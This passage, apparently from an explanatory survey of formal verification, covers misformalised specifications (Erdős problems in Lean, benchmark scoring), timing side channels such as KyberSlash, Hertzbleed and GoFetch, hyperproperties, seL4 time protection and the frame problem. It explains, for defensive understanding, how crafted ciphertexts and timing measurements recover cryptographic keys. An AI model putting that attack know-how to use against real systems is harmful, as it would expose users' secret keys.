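| Yang and colleagues | 164 | A proof that it accepts each correct example, and no proof that it accepts a wrong one | Gemini 3 Pro Preview 28.0%, GPT-5 15.2%, Claude Opus 4.5 14.6%, GPT-4o 4.3%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8%, DeepSeek-V3.1 1.2% |

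These numbers depend on the scoring methods at least as much as on the models. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the best available prover, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had to find all the proofs, and with it only 30.5% of specifications written and reviewed by human experts passed every correct example. Gemini's own score of 28.0% is therefore close to the highest possible with this prover, and it may be a poor measure of how good the specifications were.

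Every specification that passed all the correct examples also survived the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that such specifications are usually precise, but the test may also have missed weak ones. A specification fails at this stage only if the model judges that it accepts a wrong example and then proves that it does, so a mistaken judgement or a failed proof lets a weak specification through.

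One set-up in Nair and colleagues' study scored zero because the testing software was faulty. All 165 of that set-up's failures came with error messages from the software, as did 357 of the 469 failures across the four set-ups. Nair and colleagues do not claim to have measured how often GPT-5.6 Sol misreads a task.

When a specification is checked by comparing it with a reference, someone still has to check the reference. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of CLEVER's 161 references to be arguably wrong, and found 13 more tasks whose descriptions allow a legitimate reading different from the reference. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. When the researchers asked Claude for several readings of each of 105 tasks, it produced 290 specifications, of which 15 were provably equivalent to a reference. The equivalence test also accepts any specification that nothing can satisfy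 as a match for a reference that nothing can satisfy, because the two are logically equivalent.

Agarwal and colleagues used contest data instead of references. On the website Codeforces, competitors try to break each other's solutions with awkward inputs, called hacks, and the site records which inputs were valid and which outputs were right. These records provide realistic wrong examples. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeds on 77% of tasks if one counts only the examples that a specification should accept, but on 58% if one also counts the examples that it should reject.

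The same model could often solve a problem it had failed to specify. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 tasks where each input has a single right answer and the model's specification was wrong. The model wrote a working Python program for 153 of them. Writing a specification requires some knowledge that writing the program doesn't, such as which inputs are valid and what a wrong answer might look like. The low scores of the three open-weight models are harder to interpret, because many of their specifications didn't compile.

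### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Misformalised statements occur even in mathematics, where problems are published in careful prose and specialists check each other's formal versions. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a library of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, maintained by Google DeepMind, of which 1,642 are open problems. Its contributors have fixed 291 statements that did not capture the intended mathematics. The paper sorts such errors by origin: the translator gets the Lean wrong, the original text leaves out a condition its readers would have assumed, or the original text is itself mistaken.

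Many of the library's problems come from the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a website catalogues his questions by number. Problem 978 asks whether a polynomial f of degree k has infinitely many values f(n) that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. Contributors who tried to formalise it found that the question needed extra conditions. For instance, if the (k − 2)th power of some prime divides every value of f, the answer is trivially no. The website's wording now excludes that case.

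A vague question can also receive a proof before anyone has settled what it means. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that on 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, had proved problem 728. But the website's wording was vague and it was unclear what Erdős had intended, so the theorem Aristotle proved might not have been the one he asked for. People regarded the problem as fully resolved only after Aristotle produced another formal proof two days later, following an exchange that involved GPT-5.2 Pro.

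A proof can fall short because of the Lean statement alone. The library's version of Problem 124 contained an unintended extra hypothesis, so a proof that relied on it would have covered fewer cases than the real problem. Aristotle's proof happened not to use the hypothesis, so it still held after the statement was corrected.

*LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper on turning research proofs into Lean, reports that DeepMind graded 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems and found only 6.5% of them "meaningfully correct". It claims that a complete Lean proof closes this gap, which is true for solutions whose reasoning fails. But Lean will also accept a valid solution to a trivial reading of the problem if someone has formalised that reading.

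The library's maintainers use this to find errors. DeepMind's prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove every statement in the library, and when people inspect its successes, they mostly find misformalised statements. A routine automated run is unlikely to solve a problem that has been open for decades, but it may easily prove or disprove a misstated version. An unexpected proof is therefore a reason to reread the statement before treating the problem as solved.

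Fixing the statement before anyone has a proof also helps. A researcher who writes both can unintentionally choose a statement that the proof happens to fit. Lean proofs have confirmed a claimed counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomial maps, using a statement already in the library. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow also used the library's statement, changing only details such as notation and labels. It establishes two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem, so readers still need to know which two.

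### Ways to test a specification

Mutation testing alters a correct program slightly and checks whether the specification rejects the result. Yang and colleagues swapped operators, such as + for − or < for ≥, and asked a language model to add subtler bugs. When an altered program's output differed from the original's, they kept that input and output as a wrong example, collecting ten for each task.

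The method is good at exposing conditions that are true but useless. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, give the example of a program that merges overlapping time intervals, with an assertion that the list of intervals has a length of at least zero, which is true of any list. When they tested the assertions that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B inserted into correct programs, the model scored 0.63 for assertions that held when the program ran correctly and 0.26 for assertions that caught the altered programs.

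Mutation testing can expose only the weaknesses that the mutants reach. The parity condition from the pairing problem rejects one of the two wrong pairings of 3 to 6, so a tester who tried only that one would have no reason to think the condition too weak. The method also assumes that the original program is right. If that program keeps one copy of each duplicate and the user wanted none, the mutants will only confirm the misreading. Changing outputs doesn't test the precondition.

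One can prove that at least one input satisfies the precondition. This rules out a precondition of "false", but not one that is too narrow. When Nair and colleagues changed their precondition to x > 0, it was satisfiable but excluded two of the three inputs the function had to handle. Checking the specification against a list of inputs it must admit catches more errors, as long as the list's author remembers the awkward ones. Proving that every permitted input has at least one acceptable output also helps, and would have closed the loophole in CLEVER's equivalence test.

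Another check is to prove statements that should follow from the specification. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 small test statements of this kind, and often includes solved cases next to an open problem. One of its conjectures is that Hadamard matrices, a kind of square grid of 1s and −1s, exist in every size 4k. Mathematicians have confirmed this for k up to 166, so if a prover disproved one of those cases, the fault would almost certainly be in the Lean definitions. But a test can't distinguish between two readings of a specification if both pass it. In the duplicates example, both readings imply that every number in the result occurs in the input. An author who has misunderstood a concept will also probably write tests that repeat the mistake.

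The remaining remedy is to check the specification with the person whose intention it should express. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user about them. For a request to find the elements shared by two lists, it asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A "no" means the result should contain no repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. If every candidate makes the same mistake, though, TiCoder finds no disagreement to ask about.

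People can also read the formal statement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 conjectures, relies on this for the 18 that its creators formalised automatically. One of the authors reviewed each of these against the original problem. Reviewers make mistakes, though. Experts had labelled the specification for common elements "strong", although an empty list satisfies it. Language models are not obviously better. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed their tests.

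### How much a person has to read

Careful reading is more realistic when the statement is short. In ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), the programmer Adam Langley describes writing a decoder in Lean for Zstandard, a widely used compression format. Part of the decoder builds a table of states from a list of symbol probabilities, and each state tells the decoder which symbol to output and how many bits to read next. Langley stated a theorem about the table-building function in ten lines of Lean, which he also put into plain English:

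1. The table has the right size.
2. Each symbol has the right number of states for its probability.
3. Reading the bits that a state asks for always leads to a valid state.
4. For each symbol that can occur and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

Several language models could prove this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. Langley checked that Lean accepted the proof and that it contained no placeholders for missing steps. He argues that beyond those checks, a proof's contents are largely irrelevant if the statement is right. He contrasts this with seL4, an operating system kernel whose developers wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C and spent about ten times as long on proving as on design and implementation.

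Even these ten lines need a careful reader. The theorem assumes that the function returns a table, so a function that always reports failure would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't fix the order of the states. Shuffling the rows of a correct table would leave all four statements true, but the decoder would misread real files, because a compressed file contains only the probabilities and the encoder and decoder must build the same table from them. Langley offers the four statements as the assumptions that a fast decoder relies on, and doesn't claim that they describe the function completely. He also tested the function on three sample tables from the format's published standard. Those tests would catch both the function that always fails and the shuffled table, while the theorem covers all the tables that the samples leave out.

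## How can code that is proved correct leak its secrets?

Langley's four statements describe the table that his function returns. Most program specifications similarly relate outputs to inputs. Cryptographic code must also hide its key from anyone who can watch it run, and they can observe more than its output.

### Finding a secret with a clock

Suppose a function checks a password of eight lowercase letters by comparing it with a guess one letter at a time, and answers "no" at the first letter that differs. The specification requires the answer "yes" exactly when the guess equals the password, and the function meets it for every input. But a guess whose first letter is right takes slightly longer to reject, because the function goes on to the second letter. An attacker who can measure the difference tries all 26 first letters, keeps the slowest, and does the same for each later letter.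 The attacker needs at most 208 guesses to find the password among about 209 billion possibilities. A function that always compares all eight letters before answering meets the same specification and doesn't have this weakness.

A timing side channel is a leak of this kind, in which a program's running time reveals something that its output does not. An early attack used one to recover passwords on TENEX, a 1970s operating system. Cryptographers became widely aware of the problem through Paul Kocher. Kocher (1995) reported in *Announce*, a message to the Cypherpunks mailing list, that an attacker could find secret keys by measuring how long a system took to process messages. The following year, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, he warned that the attack took little computation and often required only known ciphertexts.

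RSA, a widely used cryptosystem, shows how such an attack works. To decrypt a message, the computer raises a number to a secret power, which it can do quickly by going through the power's binary digits. For each digit after the first, it squares its running result, and if the digit is 1 it also multiplies by the original number. The power 13, which is 1101 in binary, takes three squarings and two multiplications, while 8, or 1000, takes three squarings and no multiplications.

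An attacker can therefore estimate from the total time how many 1s the key contains. To learn where they are, the attacker uses the fact that some numbers take slightly longer to multiply than others. An attacker who knows the first few digits can repeat the calculation up to that point for many messages and predict which messages would make the next multiplication slow. If those messages do take longer on average, the computer performed the multiplication, so the next digit is 1.

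*KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2024) quotes Kocher's list of sources of variation in running time. The list includes branches, memory reads that are faster when the data is already in the processor's cache (a small store of recently used data), and instructions such as division that don't always take the same time. Kocher also warned that compilers could introduce unexpected variation.

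### KyberSlash

Almost thirty years later, division exposed the keys of Kyber, the design that became the ML-KEM standard. The flaw was in the official reference code and several other libraries, even though their programmers had carefully avoided branches and memory addresses that depended on secrets.

A sender using Kyber represents the bit 0 by the number 0 and the bit 1 by 1665, which is about half of 3329. All the arithmetic wraps around at 3329, so 3328 is next to 0. Decryption recovers each number with some noise added, and the receiver must decide which of the two values it is closer to. The reference code did this in one line:

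```
t = (((t << 1) + KYBER_Q/2) / KYBER_Q) & 1;
```

KYBER_Q is 3329. The line doubles t, adds 1664, divides by 3329, discards the remainder and keeps the last binary digit of the quotient. The quotient is 0 for t from 0 to 832, 1 for t from 833 to 2496, and 2 for t from 2497 to 3328. The last binary digit of 2 is 0, so numbers near 0 modulo 3329 give 0 and numbers near 1665 give 1. The output is right for all 3,329 possible inputs.

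The running time can vary, however, because processors usually divide in steps and a larger numerator can take more of them. Bernstein and colleagues measured this on the Arm Cortex-M4, a small processor for embedded devices, where division by 3329 took 3 clock cycles for numerators from 1 to 2,047 and 5 cycles for those from 2,048 to 32,767. On a Raspberry Pi 2, the compiler had replaced the division with a software routine. The routine took 20 cycles longer once the numerator reached 3329, which happens when t reaches 833. Since t depends on the secret key, the running time did too.

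The programmers had some reason to think the line was safe, because compilers usually turn division by a fixed number into a multiplication. Someone who compiled the code with ordinary settings and inspected the result might find no division. But the gcc compiler generally keeps the division when it is set to produce small programs.

An attacker exploits the variation by sending crafted ciphertexts for the victim to decrypt. In Kyber512, the smallest version, the key consists of 512 whole numbers from −3 to 3. One of the researchers' ciphertexts makes a decoded value equal to 208 − 72s, where s is one of these numbers. If s is 3, the value is −8, which wraps around to 3321 and causes a slow division. For the other six values of s, the result lies between 64 and 424, and the division is fast. Replacing 72 with −72 tests for −3, and replacing it with 107 separates 2 and 3 from the rest. Timings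 are noisy, so the attacker has to repeat the measurements many times.

The code that compresses ciphertexts also divides by 3329, which causes a second leak, KyberSlash2. To reject forgeries, the receiver decrypts the message, encrypts it again and compares the result with the ciphertext it received. The attacker builds a ciphertext that decrypts to one of two messages, depending on one number in the key. The messages differ in a single bit, but encryption takes its randomness from a hash of the message, so they produce completely different ciphertexts and different numerators in about a thousand divisions. The attacker can search in advance for a pair whose encryption times differ as much as possible.

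| Leak | Device | Version of Kyber | Time to recover the key | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KyberSlash1 | Raspberry Pi 2 | Kyber512 | 2 to 3½ hours | 10 of 10 |
| KyberSlash2 | Cortex-M4, timing itself | Kyber768 | About 4 minutes | 10 of 10 |
| KyberSlash2 | Cortex-M4, timed by a second device | Kyber768 | About 20 minutes | 10 of 10 |

Three researchers at Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, noticed the first leak while writing a formally verified version of Kyber in Rust. As a first step towards proving the outputs correct, they tried to prove that the code was secret-independent, meaning that nothing an attacker could observe depended on the secrets. They translated the code into F*, a programming language with a proof checker, and used a library that treats whole numbers as secret unless the programmer labels them public. The library doesn't define division for secret numbers,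 so the F* type checker immediately rejected the line that divided one, which a check of the outputs alone would have accepted.

The same check missed the second leak, KyberSlash2, because one of the secrecy labels, which are part of the specification, was wrong. The researchers had labelled all ciphertexts as public, which seemed natural because ciphertexts travel over open networks. But the ciphertext that the receiver computes during decryption never leaves the device, and it can depend on the key. After two other researchers reported the leak, the Cryspen team corrected the label, and the type checker then flagged the division that caused it.

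Bernstein had independently found the first leak by searching code submitted to a public test framework. According to the timeline published by Bernstein and colleagues, the maintainer of the reference code asked him whether he had checked that division time varied on any particular processor for the numerators in question, and he replied with examples. The divisions could be removed with little downside, and the maintainers replaced them with explicit multiplications in December 2023, before anyone had published a working attack on the second leak.

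### Why a single run cannot show secrecy

A trace is the sequence of states in one run of a system. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace property as a set of traces, which a system satisfies if all its traces belong to the set. One example is "the system never writes to the network after reading a file". An observer can judge each run on its own, and a single run that violates the property refutes it. An observer can also check a Hoare triple one run at a time.

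Secrecy is defined by comparing runs of a program. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the standard definition, noninterference, in 1982. It requires that actions by users with high clearance not affect what users with low clearance observe. For a program that makes no random choices and has secret and public inputs, this means any two runs with the same public inputs must look the same to an observer who cannot see the secrets.

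Suppose three systems each handle one secret bit, and an attacker can observe only how long a system takes to respond:

| System | Time if the secret is 0 | Time if the secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 ms | 5 ms |
| B | 3 ms | 5 ms |
| C | 3 ms | 3 ms |

A and C are secure, but B reveals the secret bit through its running time. B has only two possible runs: it takes 3 ms when the secret is 0 and 5 ms when the secret is 1. The first is also a run of C, and the second is also a run of A. Any trace property that A and C both satisfy must contain all their runs, so it contains both of B's runs, and B satisfies it too. No trace property is therefore satisfied by all secure systems and no insecure ones.

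Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set of systems, each represented by the set of all its traces. The set of secure systems is a hyperproperty, so a specification can still name secrecy, but it has to constrain the set of all the system's runs as a whole. Some requirements unrelated to security are also hyperproperties, such as a mean response time below one second over all runs, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

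Ordinary program verifiers can still prove some of these properties by means of a method called self-composition. One makes a copy of the program P with every variable renamed, calls the copy P′, and proves a trace property of the two run in sequence. If t is a variable that records the elapsed time and h is the secret bit, system B becomes

```
if h = 1  then t := t + 5   else t := t + 3;
if h' = 1 then t' := t' + 5 else t' := t' + 3
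```

If t = t′ at the start, then t = t′ must hold at the end for all values of h and h′. This fails when h is 0 and h′ is 1, because t increases by 3 and t′ by 5. For system A, both branches add 5, so the proof succeeds. One run of the doubled program contains two runs of the original, so checking that one run compares the two.

Some properties need more copies. Suppose a system splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them across all its runs. If each run reveals one share, it takes k runs to show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if k runs are always enough to refute a hyperproperty, it can be checked as a trace property of k copies of the system. This method doesn't cover every definition of secrecy. Some definitions for systems with random choices require that for any two runs there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events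 of the other. No finite number of runs can refute this, since the missing run might always appear later.

Another way is to state in advance what the observer should see. If the specification requires a response in 5 ms whatever the secret is, one can judge each run on its own, and A passes while B fails. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, generalise this idea. They require a single function f, the same for all secrets, such that the leaked information in every run equals f applied to the public inputs. If f could change with the secret, it could return the secret, and the requirement would allow any leak.

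### How a secure design becomes an insecure program

Programmers often begin with an abstract design that leaves some choices open, then settle those choices step by step until they have a program. The program refines the design if the design permits everything the program does. Refinement preserves trace properties but may not preserve hyperproperties. A trace property is a set of runs, and if it contains all the design's runs, it also contains the program's, which are a subset of them.

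In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a design allows the output to be 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. An observer who sees a 1 cannot rule out either value of h, because both outputs are possible whatever h is. But a program that always outputs h refines this design, since the design permits each of its runs, and that program reveals the secret every time. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison et al., 2023) describes a more practical case. If the specification of a random-number function requires only that it return an integer, a function that returns a secret variable is a correct implementation.

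Van der Meyden and Zhang (2013), in *Information Flow in Systems with Schedulers*, call this the refinement paradox and trace it to work from 1988 and 1994. A designer can avoid it by leaving no choice open that an observer could detect, or by using a definition of secrecy that survives the removal of runs, such as one that requires the system to look deterministic to anyone without clearance. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* developed a third method, pop-refinement, in which a specification is a set of acceptable programs rather than a set of acceptable runs. Each step of development narrows the set, so any property that all the programs had at the start still holds at the end.

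Compilation can also introduce leaks, because the rules of the C language determine what a program computes but let the compiler choose the instructions. A compiler that follows those rules can still make a program's timing depend on a secret.

### Source code and compilers

A proof that code doesn't leak requires a leakage model, an explicit list of what the attacker can observe besides the output. The usual model records the address of every memory access and the outcome of every branch, but not the values read or written. Code is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs produce identical records. As Conoly and colleagues point out, constant-time programming is, despite its name, a rule about the flow of data, not measured time. Programmers rely on the processor to take the same time whenever the records are the same.

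Stricter definitions of constant-time code also treat the inputs of instructions known to take variable time as leaked. KyberSlash exploited such instructions. The Kyber reference code had no secret-dependent branches or addresses, so someone could have validly proved it constant-time under a definition that covers only those, and an attacker could still have extracted the key in four minutes.

Constant-time source code avoids branches by calculating with masks. To choose between x and y according to a secret bit, a programmer would normally write an `if` statement. The constant-time version first creates a mask that is all ones or all zeros, depending on the bit, and then computes

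```
(x & mask) | (y & ~mask)
```

The program performs the same operations for either value of the bit. But an optimising compiler can detect that this expression chooses between two values and replace it with a branch.

In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six kinds of processor, using many versions of the GCC and LLVM compilers and seven optimisation levels. Their tool ran each compiled program in an emulator, changing only the secret keys between runs, and compared the branches taken and memory addresses accessed. Of 5,716 programs that compiled successfully, 429 (7.5%) contained at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 368 (6.4%) contained at least one memory access whose address depended on a secret. Programs compiled for less common processors, such as MIPS and RISC-V, were worse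 affected than those for mainstream ones.

The affected libraries included HACL*, the verified library whose record Bhargavan cites in defence of formal methods. Its developers had proved its source code free of these leaks. In a function that moves one of two values according to a secret condition, LLVM replaced the mask with a branch for some processors, and for others with a calculation of the address to read from. The proof was still correct because it covered only the source code.

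These percentages do not measure how many programs an attacker could break. The researchers counted any secret-dependent operation, whether or not anyone could exploit it, and they tried an unusually wide range of compilers and settings. But they compared only eight runs for each test, so they may have missed leaks. They also did not look for variable-time instructions, so their method would not have found KyberSlash.

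PQShield, a cryptography company, found an exploitable timing leak in the ML-KEM reference code. One function uses a mask to expand a 256-bit secret message into 256 numbers, each of which is 0 or 1665. With certain settings, versions 15 to 18 of the Clang compiler turned the mask into a branch on each bit of the message. The company's demonstration recovered an ML-KEM-512 key in less than ten minutes on a laptop by timing complete decryptions. The maintainers fixed the problem by moving the selection into a separate file, so that Clang could no longer detect that the condition had only two values. No rule of C guarantees that a future compiler won't detect it.

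One can instead check the compiled program. Valgrind, a tool that finds memory errors, tracks uninitialised data through a program and warns if that data affects a branch or an address. If testers mark a secret key as uninitialised, the warnings show where the key affects a branch or an address. Bernstein and colleagues extended Valgrind to warn about divisions as well, and confirmed that it found all the KyberSlash divisions. In a wider scan of key-exchange software, the tool flagged 556 lines of code in 139 implementations, but the researchers did not work out which were exploitable. They stress that such a scan covers only the compiled programs it runs and the paths those runs take.

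A proof about the compiler itself can cover all programs. Conoly and colleagues proved that their compiler from a C-like language to RISC-V machine code preserves the constant-time property. Users of the theorem have to trust the description of the machine code, but not the source language or the compiler. The researchers left proofs about processors for later work.

### Processors that break the model

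Even machine code without secret-dependent branches or addresses can leak secrets on a real processor, and one way is through speculative execution. When a processor reaches a branch whose condition it hasn't yet computed, it guesses the outcome and keeps executing. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but the data it loaded may remain in the cache. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, used these traces to read secrets. For example, a program might check that a position lies inside an array before reading from it, but the processor might read a secret outside the array before the check finishes. The ordinary leakage model does not record that read because it is not part of the program's official run.

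Hertzbleed, an attack that Yingchen Wang and colleagues published in 2022, exploits changes in a processor's clock speed and does not need the processor to guess wrongly. Many processors lower their clock speed when they would otherwise use too much power, and their power use depends slightly on the values they process. The same instructions, with the same branches and addresses, can therefore take different amounts of time for different data. Wang and colleagues used this to extract keys over a network from constant-time implementations of SIKE, a key agreement method that was then a candidate for standardisation.

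GoFetch, an attack that Boru Chen and colleagues published in 2024, showed that the contents of a cache can depend on the values a program loads as well as the addresses it accesses. Some Apple processors scan loaded data for values that look like memory addresses, and fetch whatever is stored at those addresses in case the program needs it soon. Chen and colleagues chose inputs that would make an intermediate value look like an address only if their guess about part of the key was right, then used the cache to tell whether the processor had fetched anything. They recovered keys from constant-time implementations of RSA, Diffie-Hellman, Kyber and Dilithium, the design behind the ML-DSA signature standard.

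A programmer can respond to each attack by adding items to the leakage model, but a model that recorded every value a program processes would make almost all cryptography impossible to prove secure. Hardware designers can instead promise what will not affect timing. *Granite* (2026) describes such a promise as a two-part contract. The first part specifies what each instruction computes, as usual, and the second lists exactly which events may influence the time that an observer can measure. A proof that a processor's design meets the contract then rules out timing leaks that the contract doesn't permit.

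*SCHERI* (2026) gives two separate proofs for a processor design based on CHERI, an architecture in which every pointer carries limits on the memory it can reach. One establishes functional correctness, and the other establishes that speculative execution is secure for code that follows the constant-time rules. The security proof depends on an invariant that memory marked as secret never overlaps with other memory, which prevents a pointer to ordinary memory from reading a secret and leaking it.

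### seL4 and time protection

An operating system kernel has a harder task, because it must prevent leaks between programs whose code it cannot check. seL4's confidentiality proof compares two runs that start from the same state except for one program's secret, and shows that another program, which isn't allowed to learn the secret, observes the same things in both.

*seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announces a proof, for 64-bit Arm processors, that the kernel prevents an application from learning information without authorisation, subject to a list of assumptions. Heiser, Klein and Murray, who have all worked on verifying seL4, write in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) that the verification approach "has no concept of time" and therefore supports no claim about timing channels, although the announcement's wording seems to cover them. The proof compares the contents of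 memory and other state that the kernel tracks, but does not model the caches or the clock.

One program can spy on another through a shared cache. The spy fills the cache with its own data, waits while the other program runs, and then times how long it takes to read each piece of data back. Slow reads show where the other program's data has displaced the spy's, and therefore which addresses the other program used.

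To prevent this, an experimental version of seL4 uses mechanisms called time protection. The kernel assigns programs to different regions of the large caches, so they cannot displace each other's data. It cannot divide some hardware, such as the small caches inside a processor core, so it resets that hardware when switching between programs. The time a reset takes can depend on what the previous program did, so the kernel waits until a fixed time, chosen to allow for the slowest case, before starting the next program.

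Heiser and colleagues saw that a proof about timing doesn't need to know exactly how long instructions take, which manufacturers don't disclose. Let f(s) be the time that a step takes, where s is all the hardware state that can affect it. The proof can leave f unspecified, however complicated it is. If the kernel ensures that s is the same in both runs, f(s) is also the same, and the spy measures the same time. The question about timing thus becomes one about what is stored where, which existing methods can handle.

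Buckley and colleagues turned this plan into a machine-checked proof in 2023, but they had to deal with the refinement problem. The earlier seL4 proofs had avoided it by leaving no observable choices in the specification. Buckley's team couldn't do that, because processors may reorder memory accesses and their makers don't say how. Instead, they collected all the addresses the kernel might touch while working on behalf of one program, and proved the result for every sequence of accesses within that set. A more detailed model can only reduce the possible sequences, so the result should still hold after refinement.

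Buckley and colleagues proved that if a system already keeps secrets in the older sense, touches only addresses in the current program's own region, and switches between programs correctly, then no secret reaches the hardware state that another program can observe. The theorem assumes a single processor core, complete isolation between the programs, and hardware that can divide or reset its state as described. It excludes channels such as power use and temperature. While working on the proof, they found a weakness in the earlier implementation, which tried to hide the use of shared kernel data by loading it into the cache at every switch. They concluded that the kernel must remove the data from the cache or avoid sharing it.

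The hardware assumption was false for the mainstream x86 and Arm processors that seL4 researchers had tested, because they contained state that no instruction could fully reset. Other researchers then added a reset instruction, fence.t, to an open-source RISC-V processor, which added 0.4% to the hardware. *fence.t.s* (2024) extends the idea to a faster processor that executes instructions out of order. In its tests on an experimental version of seL4, one program tried to signal a secret through the processor's shared state while another timed itself. With the new instruction, the measured times no longer varied with the secret. These tests support the assumption for the channels they examined, but do not prove it.

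The theorem is not yet part of seL4's main chain of proofs. Liang's 2025 undergraduate thesis explains one missing step, a proof that the C code touches only the permitted addresses if the intermediate Haskell version does. Sison (2026) says the work of connecting the proofs is still under way, and in his September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, he adds mechanisms for one-way communication between programs, which also remain to be verified. Even the finished proof will depend on the hardware. Heiser and colleagues require that the kernel be able to divide or reset everything that influences execution time, including clock speed on processors where it depends on how much power the last program used, as in Hertzbleed.

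## Why can a specification not just say that nothing else may change?

A specification can require a program to do its job and change nothing else, and verifiers do check such requirements, but "else" covers only things that somebody has already put into the model. Early researchers found even that much hard to express in logic. Ruling out all side effects would take an inventory of everything that could change, and a program or a robot can change almost anything. Heiser and colleagues needed a similar inventory to keep timing from leaking secrets, because they had to account for everything that can influence how long a step takes.

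### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this problem in 1969, while working out how a machine could plan by logical deduction. In their example, a person looks up a number in the telephone book and then dials it. They had axioms for what each action achieves, but they could not prove that a conversation would follow, because the axioms allowed the person's telephone to vanish during the search. They had to add the hypothesis that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

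Murray Shanahan's *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a simpler case. One axiom states that painting an object gives it the new colour, and another that moving an object gives it the new position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. The axioms imply that it is in the garden but not that it is blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. A frame axiom fills this gap by stating that a particular action does not change a particular fact.

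Suppose a robot has 10 possible actions, its world has 100 facts that can change, and each action changes 3 of them. Of the 1,000 pairs of an action and a fact, 30 need an axiom describing an effect and the other 970 need a frame axiom. In their lecture slides *Actions*, Brachman and Levesque (2005) put the number of frame axioms needed in general at about twice the number of actions times the number of facts, since facts that are false must also stay false. They note that an object keeps its colour when someone opens a door, uses the phone or elects a new prime minister of Canada.

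The frame problem is how to avoid stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. *The Frame Problem Today* (1986), an abstract from McCarthy's files, points out that one can write these statements, called frame axioms, by hand when there are only a few actions and properties.

### Changing as little as possible

Classical logic can't express the default assumption that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. An exception, such as moving an object into a pot of paint, has to override the default, but adding an axiom in classical logic never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can cancel old conclusions. In McCarthy's version, any failure of a fact to persist counts as an abnormality, and one may conclude only what holds in every scenario with a minimal set of abnormalities.

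Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this on a very short story, now called the Yale shooting problem. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at the person. According to the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting with a loaded gun kills, which is an abnormality. No axiom gives waiting any effect. Two scenarios nevertheless fit the axioms equally well:

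| Event | Intended scenario | Unintended scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Load | The gun becomes loaded | The gun becomes loaded |
| Wait | Nothing changes | The gun becomes unloaded (abnormality) |
| Shoot | The person dies (abnormality) | The person survives |

Both scenarios have one abnormality, and no scenario has fewer. A set of abnormalities is minimal if no other scenario's set is a proper subset of it, so both scenarios are minimal. We can therefore conclude only that the person ends up alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott found the same fault in two other logics and with a different way of representing time.

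The rule fails because it minimises change over the whole story, so an unexplained change at one point can offset the absence of an expected change at another. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the scenarios in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which selects the intended one. Hanks and McDermott accepted that this works here, but noted that if several years passed before the shot, one would reasonably assume that the gun was no longer loaded. They also complained that all the reasoning was now in the preference for late changes, and that the logic added very little.

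### Successor state axioms

In 1991 Ray Reiter published a method that stays within classical logic and collects effects by fact instead of by action. Brachman and Levesque illustrate it with the fact that an object is broken. Dropping a fragile object breaks it, a bomb breaks whatever is next to it, and repairing an object makes it whole. Reiter then assumes that these are the *only* ways in which the fact can change, which gives

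```
x is broken after action a  ⇔
      a is dropping x, and x is fragile
  or  a is the explosion of a bomb next to x
  or  x was already broken, and a is not repairing x
```

This is a successor state axiom. If the action is making a phone call, the first two conditions fail, so by the third, x is broken afterwards if and only if it was broken before. One axiom therefore covers every action that doesn't affect whether x is broken. In the robot's world, 100 successor state axioms, which together list 30 effects, replace the 970 frame axioms. The method also needs one axiom per action stating when the action is possible, and axioms stating that actions with different names are different.

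It handles the Yale shooting correctly. The gun is loaded after an action if the action loaded it, or if it was already loaded and the action did not unload it. Waiting neither loads nor unloads the gun, so it stays loaded.

The axiom depends on the word "only". According to *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, Andrew Haas proposed a similar axiom in 1987, under which a robot that stops holding an object must have put it down. That is true only if nobody can knock the object out of its grip. The situation calculus, the formalism Reiter used, excludes such events. Brachman and Levesque list its limitations: every change results from a named action, only one action happens at a time, and it cannot represent how long an action takes.

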